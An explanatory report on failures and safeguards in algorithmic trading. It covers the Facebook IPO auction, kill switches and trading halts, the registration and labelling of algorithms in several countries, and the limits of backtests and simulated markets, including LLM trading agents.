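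In the auction, Nasdaq itself sold more than 3 million Facebook shares that it didn't have, worth about $129 million. About 8,000 of the missing orders entered the market at 11:30 a.m. Nasdaq acknowledged in a filing that the SEC published that many of the others never traded, or traded only after 1:50 p.m. at prices other than the auction price of $42.

The program that sent members confirmations of their trades also began to fail. Nasdaq did not know that it could work only if another part of the process had succeeded. Without a confirmation, a broker's program cannot tell whether an order has traded, is still waiting or was lost. Resending the order is reasonable if it was lost, but if the confirmation was only late and the exchange fills both orders, the broker owns twice as many shares as its client wanted.

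IR Magazine reported that traders claimed losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. Nasdaq set up a compensation scheme, which the SEC approved with a limit of $62 million. In May 2013, Nasdaq paid a $10 million fine without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. InvestmentNews' *Nasdaq to pay $10 million to settle SEC Facebook case* reports that Nasdaq's chief executive had acknowledged "poor design" in the auction software within days of the auction.

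### Which test would have found the loop

The auction failed because of how the exchange's program responded when members cancelled orders, which they normally do. Testers could have found the fault without simulating members who reacted to anything. A script that cancelled one order during every calculation would have kept the program looping indefinitely, and a few dozen orders would have been enough, let alone 40,000. The difficulty was thinking of that script. A reviewer who asked what happens if an order disappears during the second calculation might have found the fault without running any test. So Hunsader is right that the testing was inadequate, though its small volume was only part of the reason.

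In this respect the Facebook auction was much easier to test than the sale of May 2010. The selling algorithm went wrong only when other traders' responses to it raised the volume, so a test had to include participants who would respond. A test of Nasdaq's auction needed only the right sequence of messages, whether people, programs or a script sent them.

A conformance test would have checked the members' software, when the fault was in the exchange's. A broker could have passed such a test with Nasdaq a week before the auction without learning anything about what its own program would do when confirmations stopped.

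An exchange could test with little effort whether a broker's program resends unconfirmed orders. An analyst at the exchange could accept the broker's orders, match them, hold back every confirmation for ten minutes and then release them all at once. If the program had sent any order twice, both sides would see it in the totals. The broker's own duplicate check, which the American market access rule already required in 2012, might also stop the second order, but only if it counted the first as still live.

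## Kill switches and trading halts in use

If a broker's program starts sending every order twice, someone has to stop it, preferably without waiting to find out why. European law provides for this at three levels: a firm can cancel its own orders, a trading venue can cut off a firm, and a venue can pause trading for everyone.

### Who can stop what

Article 12 of RTS 6, the European Commission regulation for trading firms, requires each firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders, including its clients' orders, on any or all venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Without this information, it could stop one faulty algorithm only by cancelling every order, which a firm with a hundred working algorithms would hesitate to do.

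Article 12 covers only cancelling orders. A program that is still running can send new ones a moment later, so the firm also needs a way to shut it down, which Article 14 covers. Cancelling Knight's waiting orders in 2012 would have achieved little while its router stayed connected and Power Peg kept sending more.

Article 18 of RTS 7, the European Commission regulation for trading venues, requires a venue to be able to suspend a member or a single trader. The venue can do this on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator, the clearing house or the clearing member (the firm that guarantees the member's trades). The venue must also be able to cancel a member's waiting orders if the member asks because its own systems can't cancel them, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

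Cancel-on-disconnect automatically cancels a member's orders when its connection drops. Without it, the orders would stay in the book at old prices that the member could no longer change. Conformance tests have to check that this function works.

Article 19 requires every venue to have a mechanism that automatically halts or constrains trading for everyone. The venue must test the mechanism before use and periodically afterwards, and have a procedure for manually overriding its settings. The venue does not have to publish the exact thresholds.

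### What a kill switch leaves behind

Cancelling an order does not reverse the trades it has already produced. When Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistaken basket in 2022, the bank had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. Knight still had about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions after its orders stopped.

A stop can also leave a hedge incomplete. Suppose a firm has bought $10 million of index futures and is selling $10 million of the underlying shares to offset the risk. If someone uses the kill switch after $4 million of sales, the firm is left with $6 million of unhedged futures and loses $300,000 if the market then falls 5 percent.

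Other traders may have relied on the orders that disappear, too, as they had on the market makers whose programs paused in May 2010.

Article 14 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions". The firm needs a policy on using the kill switch, trained staff, and another way to manage the orders and positions that remain. It must test these arrangements every year.

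How much disorder a shutdown causes depends partly on other firms, which the firm's own tests leave out. The European Commission also includes the kill switch in the yearly stress test under Article 10, but the firm runs that test without affecting its live systems. The test can show that a thousand orders disappear from a dummy order book, but not what would happen in a real one if those orders made up a third of the total or if four competitors withdrew at the same moment.

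### Five seconds in Chicago

The five-second pause in E-mini futures trading on 6 May 2010, after which the price stopped falling, is the most encouraging example of a halt. It probably helped by giving programs, and people already watching the screen, time to notice a bargain and enter an order, although the price may have been about to turn anyway. Some prices in the share market kept falling despite the pause.

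The Chicago exchange used similar pauses in December 2018, stopping trading for ten seconds several times when share index futures fell sharply at the start of the evening session. According to its statement in investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018), it accepted limit orders during the pauses but rejected orders that had to trade at once, including slices of larger orders that algorithms were carrying out. The exchange argued that the pauses let more participants enter and prevented a worse fall.

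An execution algorithm with a deadline has to make up for rejected slices later. If many algorithms catch up in the same few seconds, they could recreate the pressure that caused the pause.

### The morning of 1,278 halts

After the 2010 crash, American exchanges introduced limit up-limit down, a system that pauses trading in one security at a time. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how it worked in 2015. Each security had a price band around a reference price based on its average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies and heavily traded funds, the band was 10 percent either way during the first 15 minutes of the trading day and 5 percent for most of the rest. If the best offer fell to the bottom of the band, or the best bid rose to the top, and stayed there for more than 15 seconds, every US venue stopped trading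 the security for at least five minutes.

Trading halts were severely tested on Monday 24 August 2015. The following figures come from an SEC staff note whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 a.m. Five minutes later, it was back above its opening price. For exchange-traded products, mostly funds like SPY, the volume of orders waiting near the best price was more than 90 percent below normal for that time of day.

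The SEC counted 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, and 220 were in other securities. Markets Media (2016) reported that an executive at the exchange company Bats gave a higher total of 1,529.

Market makers normally value a fund from the prices of the shares it holds or the prices of similar funds. That morning, many of those prices were missing. The New York Stock Exchange opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks. Halted funds had no current prices either, so market makers could not use them to value other funds.

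Gerig and Murphy found that the quarter of funds that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to halt as the quarter that moved least closely with it. So the halts were concentrated among funds that traders could otherwise have valued by comparing them with one another. Missing prices weren't the whole problem, because a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though all the shares listed on Nasdaq had opened on time.

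Trading was also difficult to restart after a halt. Eric Noll, who ran the broker Convergex, told an SEC committee that market makers often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which perpetuated the cycle (SIFMA, *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*). Sixty percent of the halts interrupted a recovery, since they came while prices were rising from their lows (Nadig, 2015, *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*).

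Meanwhile, the market-wide halt, which stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, never triggered because New York's cautious opening procedure had in effect disabled it. The index provider generally used prices only from each share's home exchange, and it used Friday's close for shares that had not yet opened in New York. The published index therefore fell only 5.2 percent, while SPY's holdings lost 8 percent at live prices.

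It isn't clear that this did any harm, since a 15-minute halt might also have interrupted the recovery. But separate tests of the opening procedure and the market-wide halt could easily have found nothing wrong with either.

Markets Media reported that the exchanges responded by planning fewer pauses and a standard automated way to reopen trading. The SEC (2019) later approved the limit up-limit down pilot as a permanent system.

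### When a halt removes a price that others need

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by nearly 10 percent against the dollar in about 40 seconds. It regained most of the loss within ten minutes. During the episode, an automatic pause stopped trading in sterling futures, but banks and other dealers could still trade the currency itself.

Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, used a model to estimate that the sell orders they observed should have lowered the price by between 1.03 and 2.87 percent. The pound's 1.8 percent fall in the first 15 seconds fits that range, but the rest of the fall was much too large for their model to explain. Dealers leaving the market made the crash worse, according to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*.

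The futures pause may have driven some market makers away, because some use the futures price to set their quotes for the currency. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, said in a report quoted by The Independent that the pause and a shortage of orders on the main currency platform "encouraged further withdrawal" by dealers who relied on data from the two venues.

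Noss and colleagues thought it was hard to know how much the pause contributed, because there were other explanations, such as the lower risk limits of some of the staff on duty at that hour. BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) likewise attributes the event to a range of factors.

An accidental halt in 2025 supports this explanation. On 28 November, a cooling problem at a data centre stopped all trading on CME Group's futures exchange. Currency futures account for only about 2 percent of the volume of direct currency trading. Yet the gap between buying and selling prices widened to two to four times its normal size in currencies with active futures, and by as much as 124 times at some non-bank market makers, according to *CME outage sparks FX soul search*. *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems* reported that at least one non-bank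 market maker withdrew its prices.

In this case, futures trading stopped for a reason unrelated to currencies, which avoids the main difficulty in interpreting the 2016 episode. But EBS, a venue for direct currency trading, went down at the same time, so that outage may have caused some of the damage.

### South Korea's record year

South Korea's main share market halts for 20 minutes if its index, the KOSPI, falls 8 percent from the previous close and stays there for a minute. The exchange introduced the rule in 2000 and had halted trading under it six times before 2026. On 6 November 2026, three minutes after the opening, the exchange imposed its tenth halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

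Prices often kept falling after trading resumed. Bloomingbit reported that the index closed down 12.06 percent on 4 March (*A ‘promised rebound’ within 30 days*) and 9.99 percent on 23 June.

The exchange also has a "sidecar", which suspends program trading (orders sent by computers) for five minutes. It triggers when KOSPI 200 futures move 5 percent and stay there for a minute, and applies only to program orders in the direction of the move. Ordinary investors' orders and futures trading continue. By late September, the exchange had used it 49 times in 2026, compared with 26 times in 2008 (Im, *Do Korea's sidecars still work?*, 2026). On 28 and 29 July, the sidecar triggered first, but prices kept falling until the full halt followed. On 6 November, the full halt came first, and the sidecar triggered at 9:34 a.m., shortly after the halt ended (Xinhua, *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct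 amid tech sell-offs*, 2026).

The halts may still have helped, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. The November fall followed a sell-off in American technology shares, and 20 minutes without trading could not change that news. A short pause is more likely to help when buyers are only briefly absent, as in Chicago in 2010. But a price move triggers the halt in both cases, and Im notes that the sidecar makes it hard to distinguish a real disruption from a temporary adjustment.

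The traders had also changed. According to Financial News (2026), five of the year's first seven full halts came after the end of May, when funds that magnify the daily moves of Samsung Electronics and SK hynix began trading. That timing doesn't establish a cause, but the sidecar's thresholds date from 2001, so nobody could have tested them against those funds when setting them.

### Can a halt attract the price?

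A halt can also worsen the fall that comes before it. If the index is down 7 percent and everyone knows that trading stops at 8, anyone who has to sell that day has a reason to sell before the halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that critics of the sidecar make the same argument, and add that orders build up during the suspension and flood in when it ends.

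Chen and colleagues modelled the effect in a 2024 article in the Journal of Finance, which Kim (2025) summarises. In their model, two investors with different expectations trade a share, with and without a halt rule. With the rule, volatility rises as the price approaches the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Investors are worse off overall, though a halt can help if many of them are irrational speculators. The researchers found the model's main patterns in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020.

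This is decent evidence that a known threshold changes behaviour before anyone reaches it. It is weaker evidence against halts in general, because the benefit of a halt depends on who is trading. Europe lets venues keep their thresholds secret, which may reduce the rush to trade before a halt, although traders can guess the thresholds from past halts.

The United States abandoned its own sidecar in 1999 after the SEC found that halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price. Hong Kong uses a different design, which lets trading in a major share continue for five minutes within a price band.

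### Designing a stop

One question these cases raise for anyone designing a stop, including one for AI agents, is who may trigger it. RTS 6 requires firms to keep their monitoring staff reachable by venues and regulators at all times, and to test the contact arrangements. That would have helped Nasdaq in 2022, when Citigroup's registered contact was out of date. But the pound fell in 40 seconds, and in a crash that fast the first stop has to be automatic, though people can decide when to restart.

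South Korea's one-minute wait avoids halting the market over a momentary error, but the fall in the pound would have ended before the wait did. Even the American system's 15 seconds would have taken up more than a third of the fall. A faster trigger needs a more reliable signal, and the 2015 index shows that the signal has to keep working when other safeguards have already stopped part of the market.

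The safe state is hard to define. An algorithm with no open orders may seem safe to its owner, but if every algorithm withdraws its orders, the market has no buyers. A market maker might do better to keep quoting small quantities at worse prices, as some did in 2010. Whether that is safe for the firm depends on its positions and on how long it can go without reliable data from other markets.

RTS 6 and RTS 7 require firms and venues to test their own kill switches and trading halts, but not to test them together. A useful joint test could be fairly simple. An exchange or regulator would halt the futures in a simulated market, count how many market makers keep quoting, then reopen the futures and see which market makers return. The exchange or regulator would need each firm's actual rules for withdrawing, which firms have no reason to show their competitors.

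## Registering and labelling algorithms: India, China, Germany and an abandoned US proposal

Firms can keep their trading rules from competitors, but a regulator can demand to know which programs are in its market. Regulators have done this with labels and registers, often together. A label is a code on an order that shows where the order came from. A register lists information about the program, its developer or the firm that runs it. A regulator needs both to match an order to that information.

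| Scheme | What it identifies | Who receives the information | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Each algorithm, its provider and its orders | The exchange, through a broker | Approval, tracing and stopping |
| China | The trader, with its funds, strategy and software | The broker and the exchange | Monitoring, and extra duties for fast traders |
| Germany, later the EU | The algorithm behind each order | The trading venue, for regulators | Tracing |
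| US futures (proposed, then withdrawn) | Trading firms, which would also have kept their source code | The futures regulator | Supervision and investigation |
| US brokers | The people who design algorithms | FINRA | Competence and accountability |

### India: permission for each algorithm

India has the most demanding of these schemes. Its markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), first issued guidelines on algorithmic trading in 2012. SEBI's February 2025 circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, extended the system to ordinary investors, who had begun to connect programs to their brokers or rent programs from vendors.

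A vendor must first join an exchange's list of approved providers, and the broker must make its own checks on the vendor before working with it. The broker then needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm, and again before any change to it. The exchange gives the algorithm an identifier, which all its orders carry. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from India's National Stock Exchange, adds that vendors' strategies must run on the broker's servers so that the broker controls the risk checks.

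The identifier also lets an exchange use its kill switch on the orders from a single algorithm, as SEBI requires exchanges to be able to do. The European rules instead provide for a venue to suspend a whole member or a trader. An Indian exchange could therefore stop one bad program and leave the broker's other customers trading.

SEBI also makes the exchanges responsible for a testing procedure, monitoring of how algorithms behave, and "simulation testing of all algos". The circular does not specify whether the simulated traders must react to the algorithm being tested. British firms used "simulation" to mean replays of old data, in which other traders cannot react.

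The monthly mock trading sessions may be more useful. Brokers and vendors have to take part, so many firms' programs could interact in one test market before they do so with real money. The European rules never require this kind of test. Its quality depends on whether firms run their real strategies at realistic sizes, which they have little reason to do.

#### Disclosed and undisclosed logic

The circular calls an algorithm "white box" if users can see and reproduce its logic, and "black box" if they cannot. The provider of a black box algorithm must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm, and confirm to the exchange that the report exists. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again.

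This protects customers who would otherwise rent a strategy without knowing how it works, but it is a poor guide to how an algorithm will behave when it interacts with others. If Bordeebook had published its pricing rule, the rule would have counted as a white box and still driven up the price of the fly book. Exchanges may also fast-track some algorithms, such as those that only execute orders, although the algorithm that sold E-minis in May 2010 was an execution algorithm.

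#### Ten orders a second

Investors who write their own programs have lighter duties. According to Finsec Law Advisors, they need to register an algorithm only if it sends more than 10 orders a second to an exchange. Below that rate, their orders carry a standard tag, which shows that a program sent them but not which program.

The threshold spares hobbyists an expensive process, but it also allows a lot of trading without registration. A program could stay under it by sending nine orders a second, which would add up to nearly 200,000 orders in six hours. The limit applies to each investor separately, so if a thousand people copied the same script from a web forum, they could together send 9,000 orders a second. The exchange would see a thousand small traders with the same generic tag.

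NSE also exempts self-built programs from the mock sessions, on the grounds that the investor bears any profit or loss and the broker handles the risk controls. That makes sense if the only concern is the investor's money, but the program also affects other traders.

#### A late start, and a loophole

SEBI planned to start the scheme on 1 August 2025, then moved the date to 1 October after brokers and vendors objected. SEBI (2025) then postponed it again, letting brokers that were ready start in October and giving the others a series of deadlines. They had to apply to register at least one strategy by the end of October, complete some registrations by the end of November, and join a mock session by 3 January 2026. A broker that missed these deadlines could not take on new retail customers for this kind of trading. The full rules have applied to every broker since 1 April 2026.

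The lighter treatment for programmers soon attracted other people. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported in November that NSE had warned brokers and vendors against classifying ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" clients, the category for people who write their own algorithms. These clients must sign an undertaking that they are eligible and that they give up the right to use the exchange's grievance process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to get the undertaking may have to pay 5,000 rupees per client, up to 100,000 rupees in total. Because of this cap, a broker without undertakings from a thousand such clients would pay 100 rupees per client.

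Investors may also take an exchange's approval of a strategy as a recommendation, assuming that somebody checked whether it makes money. In 2022 SEBI had already barred brokers from advertising the past or expected returns of algorithms, which suggests that it took the risk of misleading customers seriously.

### When the market changes and the algorithm doesn't

In August 2026, India introduced a closing auction to set final share prices, which changed the environment in which approved algorithms traded. Business Today's *Closing Auction Session* (2026) reports that the Sensex share index moved more than 2,000 points within minutes on the first monthly expiry of derivatives under the new system. Outlook Money's *Sebi to Review Derivative Settlement Price Methodology Following CAS Rollout* (2026) describes steep price swings, disrupted algorithmic trades and distorted option prices in the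 auction's first month.

NSE's chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, blamed the algorithms and said traders should retrain them instead of asking SEBI to change the auction (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). SEBI meanwhile decided to review how it sets the settlement price of derivatives, so it evidently thought the market's rules might need work too.

This looks like an ideal occasion to use the labels. The exchange could group the auction's orders by algorithm to see whether a few programs drove the swings or hundreds made the same small mistake. The kill switch would be the right response in the first case, and a change to the auction in the second. No such breakdown appears to be public, so Chauhan's explanation is plausible but still an assertion.

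The episode also shows that a register entry can become outdated even when the algorithm hasn't changed. SEBI's circular requires fresh approval when an algorithm changes, and leaves exchanges to define the other circumstances that require it. An algorithm approved in June 2026 could still match its entry exactly in September but be trading under conditions that nobody had tested.

### China: report first, then trade

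In notes to its 2024 rules, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) warned that trading programs might act alike, a risk it called "strategy convergence and trading resonance", according to Conventus Law's *CSRC Issues the Administrative Rules for Program Trading in the Securities Market*. By then program trading made up more than a quarter of the volume in mainland shares, the law firm Han Kun reports.

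China's rules took effect on 8 October 2024. According to Mondaq's *CSRC's New Regulations on Programme Trading in the Chinese Securities and Futures*, an investor has to report the size of its funds, its borrowing, its expected order rate, its strategy and its software before trading. A fund manager who picks shares by hand but uses a program to buy them probably has to report too. The investor may start trading once it has reported. Unlike in India, an exchange does not have to approve each algorithm.

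The CSRC defined high-frequency trading loosely, by large numbers of orders and cancellations, and left the figures to the exchanges, which published drafts in June 2024 and final rules in April 2025. Under the final rules, which took effect that July, an account counts as high-frequency if it places and cancels at least 300 orders in one second or 20,000 in one day. The daily limit averages only about 1.4 orders a second over China's four-hour trading day, so a steady program can qualify without ever being especially fast.

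High-frequency traders must provide more information, including their server locations, a system test report and a plan for failures. Exchanges may also charge them higher fees. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Self-regulatory Rules to Promote Comprehensive Program Trading Oversight* (2025) lists provisions on information systems, inspections and orders that arrive from Hong Kong. China then extended program-trading rules to futures from 9 October 2025, according to Chambers' *CSRC Released the Provisions on Futures Program Trading*.

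A register of strategies could in principle help a regulator foresee an interaction failure. If 200 funds report that they buy small companies' shares and sell when losses reach a certain level, the regulator can guess that many of them will sell at once when prices fall. It can then add up their holdings and compare the total with normal trading volume, just as someone with the exchange's records could have compared the E-mini order with what the intermediaries were able to hold. This works only if the reports are honest and fairly specific. A description such as "quantitative stock selection" would be accurate for most of the 200 funds, but it wouldn't tell the regulator which holdings to add up.

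Even before the 2024 rules, Chinese exchanges could trace trades to an account's operator without knowing which program placed them. Caixin Global's *Stock Exchanges Pledge Equal Treatment for Chinese, Foreign High-Frequency Traders* (2024) recalls that people blamed a well-known quantitative fund manager, Ningbo Lingjun, for sudden index falls in February 2024. The exchanges had found that accounts run by the manager sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares within a minute of the opening, and restricted its trading for three days. Tracing those sales doesn't show how much of the falls came from other funds selling for the same reasons.

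### Germany: a code on every order

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 required firms that trade at high frequency for their own account to hold a licence. It also made exchange members label each algorithmic order and identify the algorithm that generated it. Firms did not have to hand over an algorithm's code or get the algorithm approved before using it.

The EU later took up the idea. Under RTS 24, its regulation on order records, the records that venues keep for regulators include codes for the algorithms responsible for the investment decision and its execution. These are the same codes that Euronext's members send. A separate regulation on transaction reports requires a firm to use a different code for each "set of code or trading strategy" that makes up an algorithm, and bars it from reusing that code later. Labelling algorithms this way costs much less than approving each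 program and reveals fewer trade secrets.

The labels are most useful when a firm runs several algorithms. Suppose a market-making program buys 1,000 shares while another program at the same firm sells 1,000. The firm's total holding hasn't changed, so anyone who looks only at that total would miss how the two trades affected other traders. With labels, an investigator can follow each program separately and see which one traded faster when prices fell.

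But each firm chooses its own codes. If 50 firms use the same vendor's algorithm, the records may show 50 unrelated codes, and an investigator would have to ask the firms to find out that they all use the same program. Firms also differ over what counts as one algorithm, which led ESMA to publish its definition. In India, the exchanges issue the identifiers and keep lists of vendors, so they are better placed to notice when algorithms come from the same source.

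### The American dispute over source code

In November 2015 the CFTC, the American futures regulator, proposed rules for automated trading called Regulation AT. Firms that traded futures by algorithm through a direct electronic connection would have had to register if they hadn't already. They would also have had to test their algorithms, use pre-trade controls and keep a repository of their source code, the human-readable text of their programs.

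The source code repository drew the most opposition. The first version of the proposal would have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena, as they could a firm's ordinary business records. Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, defended the proposal, saying the agency might need the code to reconstruct market events. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner and later chairman, objected that source code was valuable property and that a firm should be able to challenge a demand for it. Trading firms also feared leaks, because a competitor with a copy of the code could anticipate their orders or use their strategy.

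In November 2016, the CFTC softened its proposal so that staff could see source code only with a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners. It also added a trading threshold of 20,000 contracts a day on average, which cut its estimate of the number of firms covered from about 420 to about 120. These changes did not satisfy the critics, and the agency withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020.

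Both sides probably overestimated what the code would reveal about a crash. The code of the algorithm that sold E-minis in 2010 would have shown its 9 percent volume target, but not how often other traders would resell each contract. A regulator would also have needed the other firms' code and a way to run it all together.

Source code is better evidence of a fault inside one firm. Anyone who read the code for Knight's router closely might have noticed that Power Peg no longer had a working counter. But the new version of July 2012 did not contain Power Peg, so the repository would also have needed to record what was running on each server.

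In December 2020 the CFTC adopted three short principles instead. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading; they must put all electronic orders through pre-trade controls; and they must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption to their platforms. The agency argued that exchanges and firms had improved their controls since the original proposal, and that detailed rules would go out of date. The principles apply to traders of every size, and the controls don't depend on knowing what is in a trading program. The CFTC gets no new register and no special access to code.

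#### Registering the designer

Since January 2017, FINRA has required some people at American brokers to register as securities traders and pass an exam on trading rules. The requirement covers those primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a share-trading algorithm, or for supervising that work day to day, but not every programmer on a team.

This gives an investigator a name and the designer a reason to learn what manipulation looks like. It protects trade secrets and doesn't need updating with each new version. But the exam doesn't test whether the person can predict how an algorithm will affect others, and the technician at Knight who missed the eighth server probably wouldn't have had to take it, because the technician was installing code, not designing it.

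### Have labels explained a failure?

There is little published evidence that algorithm labels have explained an interaction failure, and apparently none that they have prevented one. Regulators may have used them in unpublished investigations, so the lack of published evidence doesn't prove that the labels are useless.

The best-known research with German labels predates the 2013 law. *Algorithmic Trading and the Market for Liquidity* (2013), by Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan, covers the 30 largest German shares in January 2008. Deutsche Börse had a record of which orders came from algorithms because it gave members a discount on them. Algorithms accounted for 52 percent of the volume of orders that traded immediately. They tended to take other people's offers when trading was cheap and to supply offers when it was expensive, which helps the market on an ordinary day. The label showed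 only whether an algorithm had sent the order, so it could not be used to trace one program's response to another, and the study was not designed to explain a crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues were able to study the May 2010 flash crash using account records, without codes identifying individual algorithms. Such codes might have made their analysis more precise, particularly for accounts that combined several strategies.

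By May 2022, European orders had carried algorithm codes for more than four years. The code on Citigroup's mistaken orders that month could have identified the bank's execution algorithm, but the algorithm was working normally. The mistake was a trader's typing error, which an algorithm code doesn't record.

Labels might be more useful inside a firm. If every child order from Knight's router had carried the name of the function that produced it, staff could have seen "Power Peg" and known within a minute that the new code was not the problem. The label would still have to be correct, and Knight's accident began with a flag that had two meanings.

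## Do backtests and simulated markets predict live behaviour?

A label identifies the algorithm that sent an order but doesn't show what the algorithm will do next. Firms try to predict that with backtests and simulated markets. Researchers have found that backtests predict later profit very poorly. Simulated markets are harder to judge because researchers have usually checked whether they look like real markets, and only recently whether they respond like them.

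### The 888 algorithms

Quantopian ran a website where the public could write and backtest trading algorithms. Four of its staff compared the backtest of each of 888 algorithms from the site with its results over a later period (Wiecki, Campbell et al., 2016, *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*).

The usual score for a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, which is an algorithm's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. Differences in this score explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance (an R-squared below 0.025, or a correlation below 0.16). If both sets of results follow bell curves, someone who picked the better backtest from a random pair would have found the better later performer about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

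One reason is overfitting. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 unrelated versions of a worthless strategy on one year of prices. Their Sharpe ratios will average about zero, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the best version will score about 3.2 by luck alone, which most professionals would consider excellent. Its expected score the next year is still zero. Wiecki and colleagues found that the more backtests a developer had run, the further later results fell short of the backtested ones.

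Market conditions also change. An algorithm trained on a rising market may learn to buy after every fall, a rule that worked in those years but may fail in later ones.

Finally, a backtest leaves out the market's response to the algorithm's own orders. This omission can't explain every disappointing result, because later results can also come from recorded data. For example, a researcher can wait six months and then run the unchanged algorithm on data recorded during those months. The market doesn't respond to its orders in either test, so overfitting and changed conditions are enough to explain a gap between the two results. In live trading, the market's response would be an additional source of error.

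The study also measured profit rather than safety. An algorithm can earn steady profits partly by withdrawing whenever prices fall sharply, as many did in the crash of May 2010, even though withdrawing can make the fall worse. A hobbyist's bad algorithm may lose money every week without affecting anyone else. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between firms' tests for disorderly trading and what their algorithms later did. But developers have good data on profit and strong reasons to predict it well, so their poor record is not encouraging for predictions of safety.

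### Models that have read the answers

Backtests can also mislead when a trading agent uses a large language model, because the model may have learned during training what happened in the test period. In an experiment in *Profit Mirage* (2025), several such agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in two six-month periods with similar market conditions. The first was in 2021, before the models' training data ended, and the second was in late 2024, after it ended. All the agents did much worse in the second period. Even for TradingAgents, which declined least, the Sharpe ratio fell by 56 percent. Some of the decline may reflect remaining differences between the two periods.

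Careless data handling can also leak future information into a backtest. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) explains how this happens when a tester matches news to prices by date. An article published in the evening is paired with that afternoon's closing price, so the agent can trade on the news at a price set before the article was published.

Some researchers avoid both problems with live arenas, where agents receive prices and news as they appear. But nobody can rerun a trading day with a different agent, and a rising market makes any agent that mostly holds shares look skilled. If the agents trade with imaginary money, the arena still doesn't show how other traders would respond to their orders.

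### What simulated markets get right

In the replay by Balch and colleagues, where the price drifted back after a large order, small orders moved the price in the opposite of the expected direction. When the test agent bought half the shares on offer at the best price, the average price afterwards was slightly lower than without the order, and small sales slightly raised it. The main set of orders all fell within about eight minutes of one morning, so the replay also covered only a narrow range of market conditions.

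Simulated traders can respond more sensibly, but researchers have to check whether they respond like real ones. They usually do this by comparing the simulation with "stylised facts", statistical patterns that appear in many real markets. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) collected these patterns and tested two simulated markets against them. The first had 100 simple traders who knew roughly what the share was worth but ignored the order book. The second had 50 of these, 25 who learned from recent orders, 24 who followed price trends and one market maker.

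The researchers compared the simulations with the prices of 50 randomly chosen American shares on each trading day of 2011 and with orders for JPMorgan's shares in June 2019. In both simulations, as in real markets, extreme price moves were more common than a bell curve would predict, and large moves tended to follow other large moves. In real markets, one half-hour's return is almost unrelated to the next, but neither simulation reproduced this. The mixed market also did not match the timing of real orders, and it was quietest at the start and end of the day, when real share markets are busiest.

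The mixed market was the more realistic of the two overall. But if simple traders who ignore the order book can produce realistic extremes, then such extremes are weak evidence that a simulation's traders react to orders realistically. Vyetrenko and colleagues thought that herding, in particular, would require traders who adapt to what others do.

Later work often uses the same kind of check. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) says validation is often neglected and proposes several levels of it, starting with stylised facts. For traders that read news, it adds a check on whether they use the news at a realistic rate.

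### Looking right and responding wrongly

*LOB-Impact Benchmark* provides the clearest evidence that these are separate abilities. It tested five neural networks that had learned to continue a stream of order messages, much as a language model continues a text. It inserted a large order, split into 100 child orders, and measured how the simulated price responded. It also ran each simulation with the order hidden from the network, to separate the network's reaction from the mechanical effect of using up shares in the order book.

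In real markets, the price change grows roughly with the square root of an order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. In simulated trading of shares in the chipmaker AMD, an order four times as large moved the price about 2.5 to 3.6 times as far. The simulated price also responded too strongly overall, moving 4 to 17 times as far as it usually would in a real market.

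After a real order ends, the price typically gives back about a third of its move fairly soon and about half eventually. In four of the five networks, the price instead kept moving in the order's direction. In the fifth, the price moved back, but it also drifted heavily without an inserted order, so the researchers could not treat this as a real recovery. The figures for real orders are averages from earlier research on many markets, not measurements of AMD in the same month, but that can hardly explain a seventeenfold difference.

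Simulators that resembled real trading more closely did not reliably respond more realistically. Those that best matched the historical messages tended to respond less realistically for Microsoft's shares but more realistically for Google's.

*Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026) reports a related failure in a language model trained on orders from an artificial market. The model generated almost perfectly valid sequences, in which traders cancelled only existing orders and bought only at the best available price, but it had not learned the state of the order book that those sequences implied.

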